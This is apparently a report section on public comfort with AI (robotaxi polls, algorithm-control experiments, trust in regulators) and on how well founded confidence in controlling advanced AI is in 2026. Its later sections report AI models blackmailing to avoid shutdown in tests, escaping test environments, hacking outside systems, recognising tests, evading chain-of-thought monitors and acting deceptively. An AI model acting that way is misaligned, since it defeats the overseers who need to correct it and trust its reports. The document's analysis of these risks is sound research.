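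The effect also depends on what people learn. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026. The speaker was Nate Soares himself, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that AI far more capable than people would probably kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, interviewed him on stage and raised counterarguments.

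Before and after the event, the audience estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanently disempower people if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people who attended, 89 answered both surveys. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but most people did not change their answer, and the average rose by only about six points.

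The talk mainly affected newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher probability afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, none gave a higher probability and two gave a lower one. This makes sense if the experts had already heard the arguments. Before the talk, people who knew more about the subject were no more or less worried than the rest.

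The audience was far from typical. AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to a similar question in another survey in 2023. People who choose to attend an evening talk with such a title are likely to be worried already. Some may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, though they answered anonymously, and nobody checked whether they still held the same view a month later. The study shows that an hour of argument can make interested people more worried, but a different speaker might have reassured them.

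### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best available test of whether people become comfortable with an AI system once they can see what it does. Passengers get an obvious benefit, crashes are easy to count, and people in some cities have lived with the cars for years. Researchers still disagree about how much the safety record proves, but if good experience makes people less afraid of any AI system, it should make them less afraid of driverless cars.

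The American Automobile Association (AAA) regularly asks American drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. In early 2016, 75% said they would, according to Automotive Fleet's *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars* (2016). Augusta Free Press' *AAA* reported a drop from 78% in early 2017 to 63% at the end of that year.

Then, in March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) reported that by May, the share of drivers who were afraid of the vehicles was back up to 73%. *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?* reported that it was still 71% in the following year's survey, and that AAA blamed recent accidents for the fear.

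Fear of self-driving cars fell to 55% in 2022, rose to 68% in 2023 and was 66% in 2024, according to Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles*. In 2025 it was about 60%, and 13% of drivers said they would trust a self-driving car, up from 9% a year earlier (AAA's *For many Americans, concept of self-driving is cause for concern*).

Accidents don't explain every change. The most notorious robotaxi accident happened in October 2023, when a car run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Fear had already jumped in that year's survey, months earlier, and was slightly lower in the next one.

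Fear fell by about 15 points over nine years, with two large reversals. But the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers became less comfortable with the idea of riding in robotaxis during those years, and more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways. It included only drivers who knew something about vehicle automation, which may be one reason its results differ from those of the yearly survey.

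National surveys are a poor test of the effect of experience, though, because very few people have ridden in a driverless car. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reports that 40% of people who had ridden in one would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of people who hadn't. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, found a similar gap in a 2026 survey of 8,567 adults. About 72% of riders would be at least somewhat comfortable riding alone in a driverless car, compared with 21% of non-riders.

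Much of this gap must come from selection, since people who are terrified of driverless cars don't order them. Riders are also younger, richer and better educated than other Americans, and these groups are more comfortable with the cars anyway. As Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, prepared to launch in Denver, a Colorado Polling Institute survey found that 58% of voters there who had never ridden in a robotaxi were unlikely to try one. If only willing people ride, comparing riders with non-riders will always overstate how much riding reassures people.

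Opinion in cities with robotaxis is more useful evidence, because residents live with the cars whether they ride or not. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* describes a survey of more than 3,000 Americans in which 52% of people in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. Even where Waymo operated, only about 30% of parents would let their children ride. But Waymo may have chosen to launch in cities that were already friendly to new technology.

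GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) reports that the share of San Francisco voters who supported allowing driverless passenger services rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025, while strong opposition fell from 35% to 16%. Supporters' most common reason was that the cars were safer than human drivers. GrowSF is a political group that campaigns for robotaxis, so its polls need some independent support.

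In a 2026 *San Francisco Chronicle* poll of 1,077 registered voters, 42% called self-driving cars a good thing, 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*. A few months earlier, hundreds of Waymo cars had stopped in intersections during a power cut. Most voters still did not reject the cars after this public failure, perhaps because they had also seen them drive without trouble every day.

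Los Angeles shows that people can remain afraid of robotaxis even when the cars operate in their area. In *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026), only 9% of 1,280 county residents considered the cars safe from crashes, the lowest figure for any kind of transport in the survey. Only 5% had used one in the past year, and in such a large county many people may rarely see one. However, residents rated driverless cars higher than Uber or Lyft for safety from harassment and crime. Many people evidently see a benefit in having no driver but still fear that the car will crash.

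### Does comfort with a product carry over to more capable AI?

San Francisco's experience suggests that people can become comfortable with an AI system after living alongside it for a few years. But researchers have barely studied whether living with such a system also makes people more comfortable with AI more capable than they are. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, published between 2011 and 2025, in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*. They were surprised to find that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking) was almost absent from the empirical research.

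The closest evidence suggests that people who have ridden in driverless cars trust the cars' driving more than others do, but are no less keen for people to remain in charge. Batur and Pendyala found that riders were about three times as likely as non-riders to trust AI-powered transport to be more reliable. Yet the two groups were equally likely to want to take manual control if something went wrong, and to want communities to have a say in how transport uses AI.

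A passenger learns almost nothing from fifty safe rides in a driverless car about whether people could correct a system that outthinks them, so she has good reason not to extend her comfort to such a system. Using AI might even make her more worried about it, if a chatbot does in a minute what used to take her a day and she begins to wonder what the next version will do.

But people's comfort with current AI might carry over to more capable AI without their ever deciding that it is safe. AI companies usually release a new model under the same name, in the same app and with the same friendly manner as the old one. If a chatbot became more capable than its users through such updates, they might never notice a point when they had to decide how they felt about it. Someone could talk to that chatbot every morning and still tell a pollster that she didn't want to live with AI more capable than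 people.

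## Does confidence in control make people less afraid?

People are more willing to use an AI system, and usually happier with it, when they have some control over it themselves. There is much less evidence that human supervision or laws make people less afraid of AI in general, although most people say laws would reassure them.

Suppose a bank uses a program to decide who gets a loan. An applicant has personal control if she can correct the figures the program uses or refuse to let it decide. A loan officer has supervisory control if he can overrule the program. A regulator has legal control if it can inspect the program, fine the bank or order the bank to stop using it. The applicant may have confidence in the regulator but not in the loan officer, or the other way round. If AI were more capable than people, supervisory and legal control would matter most.

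### Adjusting an algorithm's forecasts

People often refuse to rely on an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes, even if its mistakes are smaller than theirs. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would be more willing to use an algorithm if they had a little control. In the first experiment, 288 people predicted how 20 real school students had ranked in a maths test, on a scale from 0 to 100, and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 points on average.

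Only 32% of people chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged. The share was 76% when people could adjust each prediction by up to 10 points, and 73% when they could overrule half of the predictions.

A second experiment, with 816 people online, tested how much control people needed. The model was chosen by 47% of those who could not change its predictions, 71% of those who could adjust them by up to five or up to 10 points, and 68% of those who could adjust them by only two. Two points is a small adjustment to a prediction that is typically off by 17.5, and people in that group changed the predictions by only 1.3 points on average. People seem to have wanted some control without caring much how large it was.

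People have the same desire when the predictions come from another person. In a further study, some people could rely on the predictions of an earlier participant who was not an expert, and others could rely on a model. Allowing small adjustments raised the share who relied on the participant from 21% to 41%, and the share who relied on the model from 46% to 69%. Some of what looks like distrust of algorithms may be reluctance to accept anyone else's mistakes without being able to correct them.

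The first two experiments measured whether people chose the model, which they might do without feeling at ease. In a third experiment, with 818 people, the researchers decided who could adjust the model during a first round of ten predictions. Those who could were more satisfied with the process, but not clearly more confident that it had worked well. Everyone then picked a method for a second round. Of the people who had been able to adjust the model, 30% let it make every prediction unaided, compared with 12% of the others.

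Having control therefore seems to have made some people more willing to give it up. However, the people who could not adjust the model had made no predictions in the first round, so they had not learned how bad they were at the task. That may be why fewer of them handed the task over.

Participants in these experiments had little reason to be afraid, since the most they could lose was a small bonus. The results are good evidence that a little control makes people use an imperfect product, but weak evidence that it would calm someone who fears for their job or life.

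People may also not need control if they expect to do well without it. AIhub (2023) describes a study at Radboud University in the Netherlands that gave more than 1,000 people scenarios about online dating and shares. Participants were quite willing to accept an algorithm's decisions when they were reasonably sure of getting something they wanted. Control may therefore matter to people mainly when they doubt the result, as a substitute for visible benefits.

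### Controls that do nothing

People can also be more satisfied when they have controls that don't work. *The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro et al., 2018) found that giving people settings for a social media feed made them more satisfied with it, whether or not the settings worked. A fake slider that shuffled the posts at random raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. When the feed did not behave as people expected, they often blamed themselves.

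This suggests that a company could make users more comfortable with a product by adding a switch that does nothing, in which case their comfort would not be evidence that they could control it.

A later, larger test found a much smaller effect. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025), Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, including Vaccaro, asked 762 Americans to browse a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had no control setting, some had a slider that sorted posts by popularity, and some had a slider that shuffled them. The largest gap in average satisfaction between any two groups was equivalent to about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale.

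One reason is that fewer than a third of the people who had a slider used it, and only those who used it were more satisfied. Even among them, using the fake slider raised the estimated chance that someone felt in control only from 8% to 12%.

The original study may also have overstated the effect because moving its fake slider brought up new posts, and its feed showed only ten at a time. In the later study, people could find more posts by scrolling.

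When people can see the odds, they are also hard to fool about how much control they have. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people on choices that make no difference, such as picking between lottery tickets with the same chance of winning. Having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it actually improved their chances.

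Users of AI products seldom know the odds so exactly. Someone who tells a chatbot not to keep her conversations can't see whether the company has deleted them, so a false sense of control could last longer than with a lottery ticket. But the retest gives little reason to think that fake settings could comfort people much on their own.

### A person who can overrule the machine

The experiment that comes closest to testing fear of advanced AI used robots. Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed Americans a video of robots performing various tasks. They told some viewers that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands.

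Viewers of the supposedly autonomous robots saw robots in general as a greater threat to people's jobs, resources and safety. They also felt more negatively about robots and were more opposed to robotics research. So a description of a few machines affected how people felt about the whole technology. By contrast, the first conversation with a chatbot described in an earlier section did not change people's hopes for AI in society.

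The supposedly autonomous robots also seemed a greater threat to human identity and distinctiveness. Turing had expected thinking machines to humble people even if people could switch them off. This experiment suggests that obedience might make machines less humbling, but Turing was talking about machines more capable than people, which the robots in the video were not.

The experiment is limited evidence that control reassures people, for two reasons. First, the robots differed in independence as well as obedience, and a machine that acts for itself might unnerve people even if it always stopped when told. Second, the comparison does not show whether obedient robots calmed people or disobedient ones alarmed them. If most people already assume that machines obey, telling them so will not make them calmer.

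*Stay back, clever thing!* (Liebold, Ohler and Stein, 2019) also linked people's aversion to autonomous technology with their control over the situation and their concerns about human uniqueness. But the study used path analysis, which estimates how well a proposed chain of causes fits the data and can't by itself rule out others.

Naomi Aoki tested the effect of directly assuring people of human control in an online experiment in Japan, published in 2021. She asked people about using AI to prepare nursing care plans. They trusted this use of AI more when they were told that a human would still be part of each decision.

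In 2019, Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge found a similar pattern in medicine. People were reluctant to accept medical care from AI, partly because they thought it would overlook what was unique about them. The reluctance disappeared when the AI only helped a human decide.

These results are good evidence that people are more willing to accept a particular use of AI when a human supervises it, but the reason is less clear. A patient may want a doctor involved because the doctor could catch the program's mistakes, or because she wants somebody to listen to her and take responsibility. If she mainly wants to be heard, the doctor's presence would comfort her even if the doctor always approved the program's suggestions. Participants couldn't check whether the human would notice an error, so they were responding to the promise of supervision rather than its quality.

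### Labels and laws

A label saying that an independent body has checked an AI system could reassure people who will never meet the person supervising it. Scharowski's doctoral dissertation, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, includes research on such labels. In a survey of 302 people that Scharowski and colleagues published in 2023, a certification label significantly increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it. The effect was larger when the AI's decision had more serious consequences.

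The researchers also interviewed 12 people and found that labels could ease their worries about privacy and data protection, but did less for worries about how well the system performed. This makes sense, because it is easier for an auditor to check that a company stores data properly than to promise that a program will judge every case well. AI more capable than people would mostly raise worries about performance.

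Scharowski wants labels to produce trust that the system deserves. But participants saw only the label, so they could not tell a thorough audit from a careless one. A careless certifier might reassure them just as much until something went wrong.

The evidence on laws is mostly people's predictions of how they would feel. In 2022 and again in 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, asked the public what would make them more comfortable with AI. The share who chose laws and regulations rose from 62% to 72%. In the 2024 survey, 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm.

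People don't predict their own feelings very well, though, and this question makes it easy to say yes. Someone asked whether a law would help has no particular law in mind, so she can imagine one that works. The actual law may be full of exceptions, and she may never hear of it. The ten-point rise also doesn't show that laws had become more reassuring. People may have become more worried and wanted more protection.

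Most Americans also want more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Pew Research Center found that 61% did in 2025, up from 55% in 2024. But only a minority of voters are confident that the federal government can regulate AI properly. Fox News polls put the share at 39% in 2023 and 36% in 2026, a difference small enough to be chance. Because that confidence has hardly changed, these polls can't show whether Americans would worry less if it rose.

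The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, might seem to offer a better test. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* includes surveys by the polling company Ipsos. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany and 10 in France, where the law applies, but by only five in Great Britain, which has no comparable law.

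But the rise covers two years before the law existed, and most of the law's rules did not yet apply when Ipsos conducted the latest survey in March and April 2025. The figure rose nine points in China, which the law does not cover. A better test would be whether Europeans become calmer than similar people elsewhere once regulators have used the law to stop something.

### Wanting control is not the same as being calm

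Public support for regulating AI doesn't necessarily mean that regulation would comfort people. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. People in all seven countries strongly supported regulation, and support was stronger among those who saw AI as a high risk. Fear seems to make people want control, so support for regulation can be high because people are afraid.

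People who trusted their government were no more likely than others to support regulation. Many people evidently want rules from a government they distrust, perhaps because they trust AI companies even less or see no alternative.

Lundgren and Tallberg also tested what sort of regulation people want. They asked participants to choose between pairs of imaginary proposals that differed in whether they aimed for safety or innovation, whether the government or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. Participants chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones. The gaps between government and company control, and between national and international rules, were about a quarter as large.

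Participants cared more about what the rules were for than about who enforced them. They clearly preferred government control of AI to company control in policing and war, but not at work. This suggests that the public would judge a regulator partly by whether it seemed to put their safety first. But the study measured which proposals people preferred, not whether any of them made people less afraid.

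### Trust in government across countries

Countries differ greatly in how far people trust their government with AI. Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries about this in 2025.

| Country | Trust their government to regulate AI responsibly |
|---|---|
| Singapore | 81% |
| Indonesia | 76% |
| Malaysia | 73% |
| Thailand | 70% |
| Average of all countries | 54% |
| Australia | 46% |
| South Korea | 46% |
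| Japan | 32% |
| United States | 31% |

People in the four Southeast Asian countries are also among the most hopeful. According to Stanford HAI, more than 80% of them expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, and more of them are excited about AI products than nervous. North Americans and Europeans tend to be more nervous and less excited. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, similarly found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America.

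The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG found a related pattern in a study of 48,340 people in 47 countries. In India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, more than 80% of employees said they regularly used AI at work, and trust in it was similarly high. In most North American and European countries, about half used it regularly and 40% to 48% trusted it.

All this fits the idea that trust in regulators makes people calmer about AI, but in some countries trust in government is a poor predictor of how people feel. Ipsos found the same level of trust in Australia and South Korea. In a Pew survey of 25 countries that year, though, about half of Australians were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 16% of South Koreans, the lowest share of any country surveyed.

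Japan also doesn't fit the idea that confidence in control makes people less afraid. Its people trust their government with AI almost as little as Americans do, but in 2023 only 23% told Ipsos that AI products made them nervous, the lowest share in that survey. Indians trust their government more than average (65%), yet their nervousness rose 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest rise of any country.

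Stanford HAI found that countries' excitement about AI did not closely match their nervousness about it, so a trusted government might make people more hopeful without making them less nervous. The Southeast Asian figures support a link between trust and hope more clearly than one between trust and calm.

### Economic growth, urban samples and answering style

Southeast Asians could be hopeful about AI for reasons other than trust in government, such as economic growth. People who have seen incomes rise as new technology arrived may expect the same from AI, and may also credit their government for the growth. Trust in government and hope about AI would then be correlated even if neither caused the other.

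Economic growth explains why South Koreans are less worried about AI better than trust in government does. They are the least worried people in Pew's survey, but they trust their government no more than Australians do. Older South Koreans have seen their country go from poor to rich. Growth could also explain attitudes in Singapore, which grew rich just as fast. Lundgren and Tallberg likewise suggest that people in China and India put less weight on safety because they want growth driven by technology.

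But growth can't be the whole explanation either. India's economy was growing quickly while Indians became more nervous about AI, and Japan's has grown slowly since the early 1990s, yet people there aren't especially nervous. Ipsos asked more directly about benefits, including whether AI would reduce the time it takes people to get things done. In China, 78% of respondents thought it would, as did more than 60% in Southeast Asia, compared with 56% across all countries surveyed. People in Asia may be more hopeful partly because they expect to gain more.

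Another possible explanation is who the surveys reached. The Melbourne and KPMG study used an online survey, and Stanford HAI warns that the Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than other Nigerians. Ipsos warns similarly about its respondents in several countries, including Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand. A software engineer in Jakarta and a rice farmer in Java may feel very differently about AI, and an online survey is far more likely to reach the engineer.

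Such samples probably exaggerate how much people in poorer countries use AI. Data on whole populations show more AI use in richer countries, but the survey of employees found the most use in several emerging economies. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, differences between countries remained after adjustment for age and education. The adjustment helps, but the data still don't include the opinions of people who are never online.

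Online samples don't seem to explain Indonesians' high trust, however. Pew interviewed people there face to face in 2025, and 74% trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, close to the 76% in Ipsos's online survey. The results for the United States differed more, at 44% in Pew's survey and 31% in Ipsos's, perhaps because of the wording or the sample. A ten-point gap between two countries may therefore mean little, but Indonesia is far ahead of the United States in both surveys.

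In some countries, people also tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out. Ipsos asks separately whether people agree that AI makes them excited and that it makes them nervous, so someone who agrees with everything would say yes to both. This tendency can't explain the results for China and Indonesia, where excitement was the highest in the survey but fewer than half were nervous.

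A habit of agreeing would not have affected the result of Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, because participants had to pick one of two proposals. Chinese and Indian participants still had the weakest preference for safety over innovation, so at least some of the difference between countries is real.

The way people answer surveys may explain more about Japan. In a 2026 survey by Ipsos and Google about AI companions, 18% of Japanese respondents said they didn't know how they felt, almost twice the average for all countries. If many people in Japan prefer not to express a strong opinion, few will say they are nervous or that they trust the government, whatever they feel. Politeness or caution could also inflate reported trust in countries where people hesitate to criticise the government to a stranger.

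### When the government changes hands

Comparing people within one country avoids many of these difficulties. The United States provides a rough test, because Republicans and Democrats tend to trust the federal government more when their party holds the presidency. If trust in government makes people less worried about AI, then when the presidency changes parties, the new president's party should become less worried and the other party more worried.

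In 2021, under President Biden, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By 2025, under President Trump, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and the two parties were about equally concerned. By June 2026, Democrats were more concerned than Republicans, by 56% to 49%.

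The gap between the parties moved in the direction the reassurance claim predicts. But Republicans were slightly more concerned in 2026 than in 2021, even though their party was now in power. If trust in the government did reassure them, other causes of worry outweighed it. Democrats may also have been reacting to the new president's friendship with several technology executives, or adopting their own politicians' views, rather than thinking about who could control AI.

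### How far does the evidence show cause?

Randomised experiments have shown that giving people a little control over an algorithm makes them more willing to use it, and that people trust some uses of AI more when a human remains involved or an independent body has certified the system. It is less certain how far these findings apply to fear. The robot experiment measured fear most directly, and people in it found robots more threatening if they could ignore commands. However, it measured reactions to a video rather than feelings after months of living with such machines.

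No experiment has shown that AI laws make the public less afraid. Comparisons between countries can't show this either, because trust in government varies together with economic growth, the benefits people expect from AI, and how they tend to answer surveys. People may also trust regulators because they already like AI, rather than like AI because they trust regulators.

Researchers could learn more by studying a real regulator's decision. The first time a regulator orders a company to withdraw a dangerous AI system, they could tell half of a random sample about the order and survey everyone a month later. The news might reassure some people that someone can stop AI, and frighten others by showing that a company had released something dangerous. If these reactions cancelled out, the average level of fear could look unchanged.

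Such an experiment would still provide little evidence about AI more capable than people. Passengers believe that a pilot can fly the plane, and borrowers believe that a loan officer can read their files, but people may reasonably wonder how a human could supervise a machine far more intelligent than any human. The assurance that calmed people about nursing care in Japan could then make them more suspicious.

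## How well founded is confidence in control today?

People have good reason to think that the AI systems of mid-2026 would not cause a catastrophe, mainly because those systems were not capable enough to do so. People have much less reason to think that anyone could control AI that is more capable than humans. Companies test and supervise their systems far more carefully than they did a few years ago. But although outside reviewers agreed in October 2026 that one leading company's models posed little risk, they were not confident that the company's methods would have revealed a larger one.

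### What would justify confidence?

Confidence in an AI system needs support similar to what backs confidence in an elevator's brake. Passengers rarely think about the brake, and they don't need to, because engineers designed it to grip no matter why the car falls, inspectors who don't work for the building's owner check it, and someone can shut down the elevator if it fails the check.

The system has to behave safely in situations nobody has tested, because millions of users will put it in far more situations than its developers can try. The tests must be able to detect a dangerous system, or passing them is little evidence of safety. People outside the company have to see the evidence, since the company profits if the system is judged safe. If something goes wrong, people must be able and willing to stop the system and correct it before the harm becomes permanent.

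Safety is harder to test in AI models than in elevators. An elevator's brake works the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but an AI model can sometimes tell that it is being tested and may behave differently.

### Why reassurance from limited capabilities expires

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the company's models as of July. It rates the overall risk from misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developers did not intend, as low. The previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The report argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment the company knows about would probably do little harm, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely to run through all of a model's behaviour. If a model did have such a flaw,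 Anthropic considered it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk. But they agreed mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

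A bank can be sure that a trainee with no access to the accounts has not stolen millions, whether or not he is honest. But that assurance ends when the bank promotes him to branch manager, because the bank still doesn't know what he would do with access. Each more capable AI model is like a promoted trainee. Companies are working hard to remove the limits that METR found reassuring, so confidence in later models will have to rest on something else.

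In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR accepted that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, partly because the models' capabilities were limited. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that the risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6, though it found several steps of Anthropic's argument weak.

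This kind of reassurance also requires a good measure of what models can do, and the existing tests are becoming too easy. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed, and the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged, partly from information that Anthropic supplied, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

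In November, METR examined the danger that AI could take over AI research and speed it up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic has released more capable models since then, so this verdict, even if correct, is out of date.

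### Does good behaviour carry over to new situations?

As models become more capable, people's safety will depend more on how the models choose to behave. Companies try to shape this through alignment training, which uses examples or descriptions of the behaviour they want. The training can't cover every situation, so the model has to apply what it learned to new ones.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied how well this works at Anthropic. It used fictional tests that tempt a model to do something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, gave in 22% of the time on average across three tests. The researchers then trained copies of it in different ways and measured the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

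| Extra training | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More dilemmas of the same kind, with reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

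The advice examples are the most encouraging. In them, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the AI helped the user think through the choice. Although the AI neither faced that choice itself nor took any action, a small amount of training on these examples worked as well in the tests as 28 times as much training on near copies of the tests. The model also did better on a broader check of its behaviour, which suggests that it had learned something more general than how to pass the tests.

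Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those used to test it, and the model's rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call training on dilemmas so close to the test risky because it can hide misalignment from the test without removing much of it.

Examples of good behaviour also don't fully determine what a model learns from them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents that described different principles for how each should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models ended up with different values. This gives developers a new way to shape a model's values, but it also means they can't predict those values from the examples alone.

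In December 2026, a colleague at Anthropic was less hopeful, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts (Lindsey, 2026). This is compatible with the May results, which came from controlled experiments on older models. Developers can sometimes make good behaviour carry over to new contexts, but not yet reliably.

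Real AI models have already misbehaved. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into the company's internal systems during testing and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had also escaped from test environments. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded 19 unauthorized actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities.

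These incidents don't show that the models had a secret plan. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that Claude's hacking of outsiders was best understood as the result of a misconfigured test, though it later walked the letter back. But even if that explanation is right, the models went beyond the limits people had meant to set. A machine can do that without a secret plan, as in Wiener's example of the bottle factory.

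### Can tests and monitoring reveal a dangerous system?

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder. Models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in them, so developers could miss a dangerous ability. Anthropic acknowledges in a list of limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as the models grow.

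Developers can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. A model that plans to cheat often writes down the plan, so a person or another program can catch it. Lindsey warns that this method may become less useful as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

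OpenAI found a similar change in GPT-6 Astra. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model respects safety restrictions more reliably than its predecessor, but that its chain of thought is harder to monitor and it can sometimes evade monitors in adversarial tests. Because the model's measured behaviour improved while one of the best ways of checking that behaviour got worse, it is not obvious whether people should have become more or less confident.

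Interpretability researchers hope to solve this by examining a model's internal activity instead of the words it produces. Lindsey's team has moved much of its effort to this work because Anthropic needs it now, but the methods must improve before they can replace a readable chain of thought. Some companies' monitoring has also had gaps.

### Who checks the companies?

Outside inspection improved a lot during 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot, begun in February, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from AI agents inside their companies. For the October review, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review, but it removed nothing.

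That month, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. It said evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Other companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators when they signed a White House accord in September.

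The first results from independent assessment are useful but limited. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave METR's main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. That may be a good reason, since publishing ways to build AI faster could be dangerous. But without that evidence, readers can't check METR's judgement and have to trust it.

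Trusting METR is still better than trusting a company to grade itself, and access can prevent a company from hiding a problem. But access can't make ambiguous results clear. METR reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what it meant.

### Will companies stop when something goes wrong?

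After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to better isolate and monitor its systems. It held back certain larger training runs for longer, and restarted one of them on 28 August under new safety requirements. It also introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before employees can use it. Only days before the pause became public, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough to continue without slowing down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

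Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

One can read this as control working. The tests found a problem before the public received the model, and OpenAI gave up a release while it was preparing to sell shares. If it had released the model anyway, people would rightly have taken that as proof that its safety tests were for show.

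But the case is also a warning. OpenAI had just tightened its safeguards and alignment training and still produced a model that failed its standards, so it evidently could not predict the result of its own training. The tests caught a model with visible faults, but that doesn't show that they would catch one that behaved well only during testing. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The public can't tell from the release alone whether OpenAI removed the cause of the trouble or, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5, mostly the symptoms that its tests measured.

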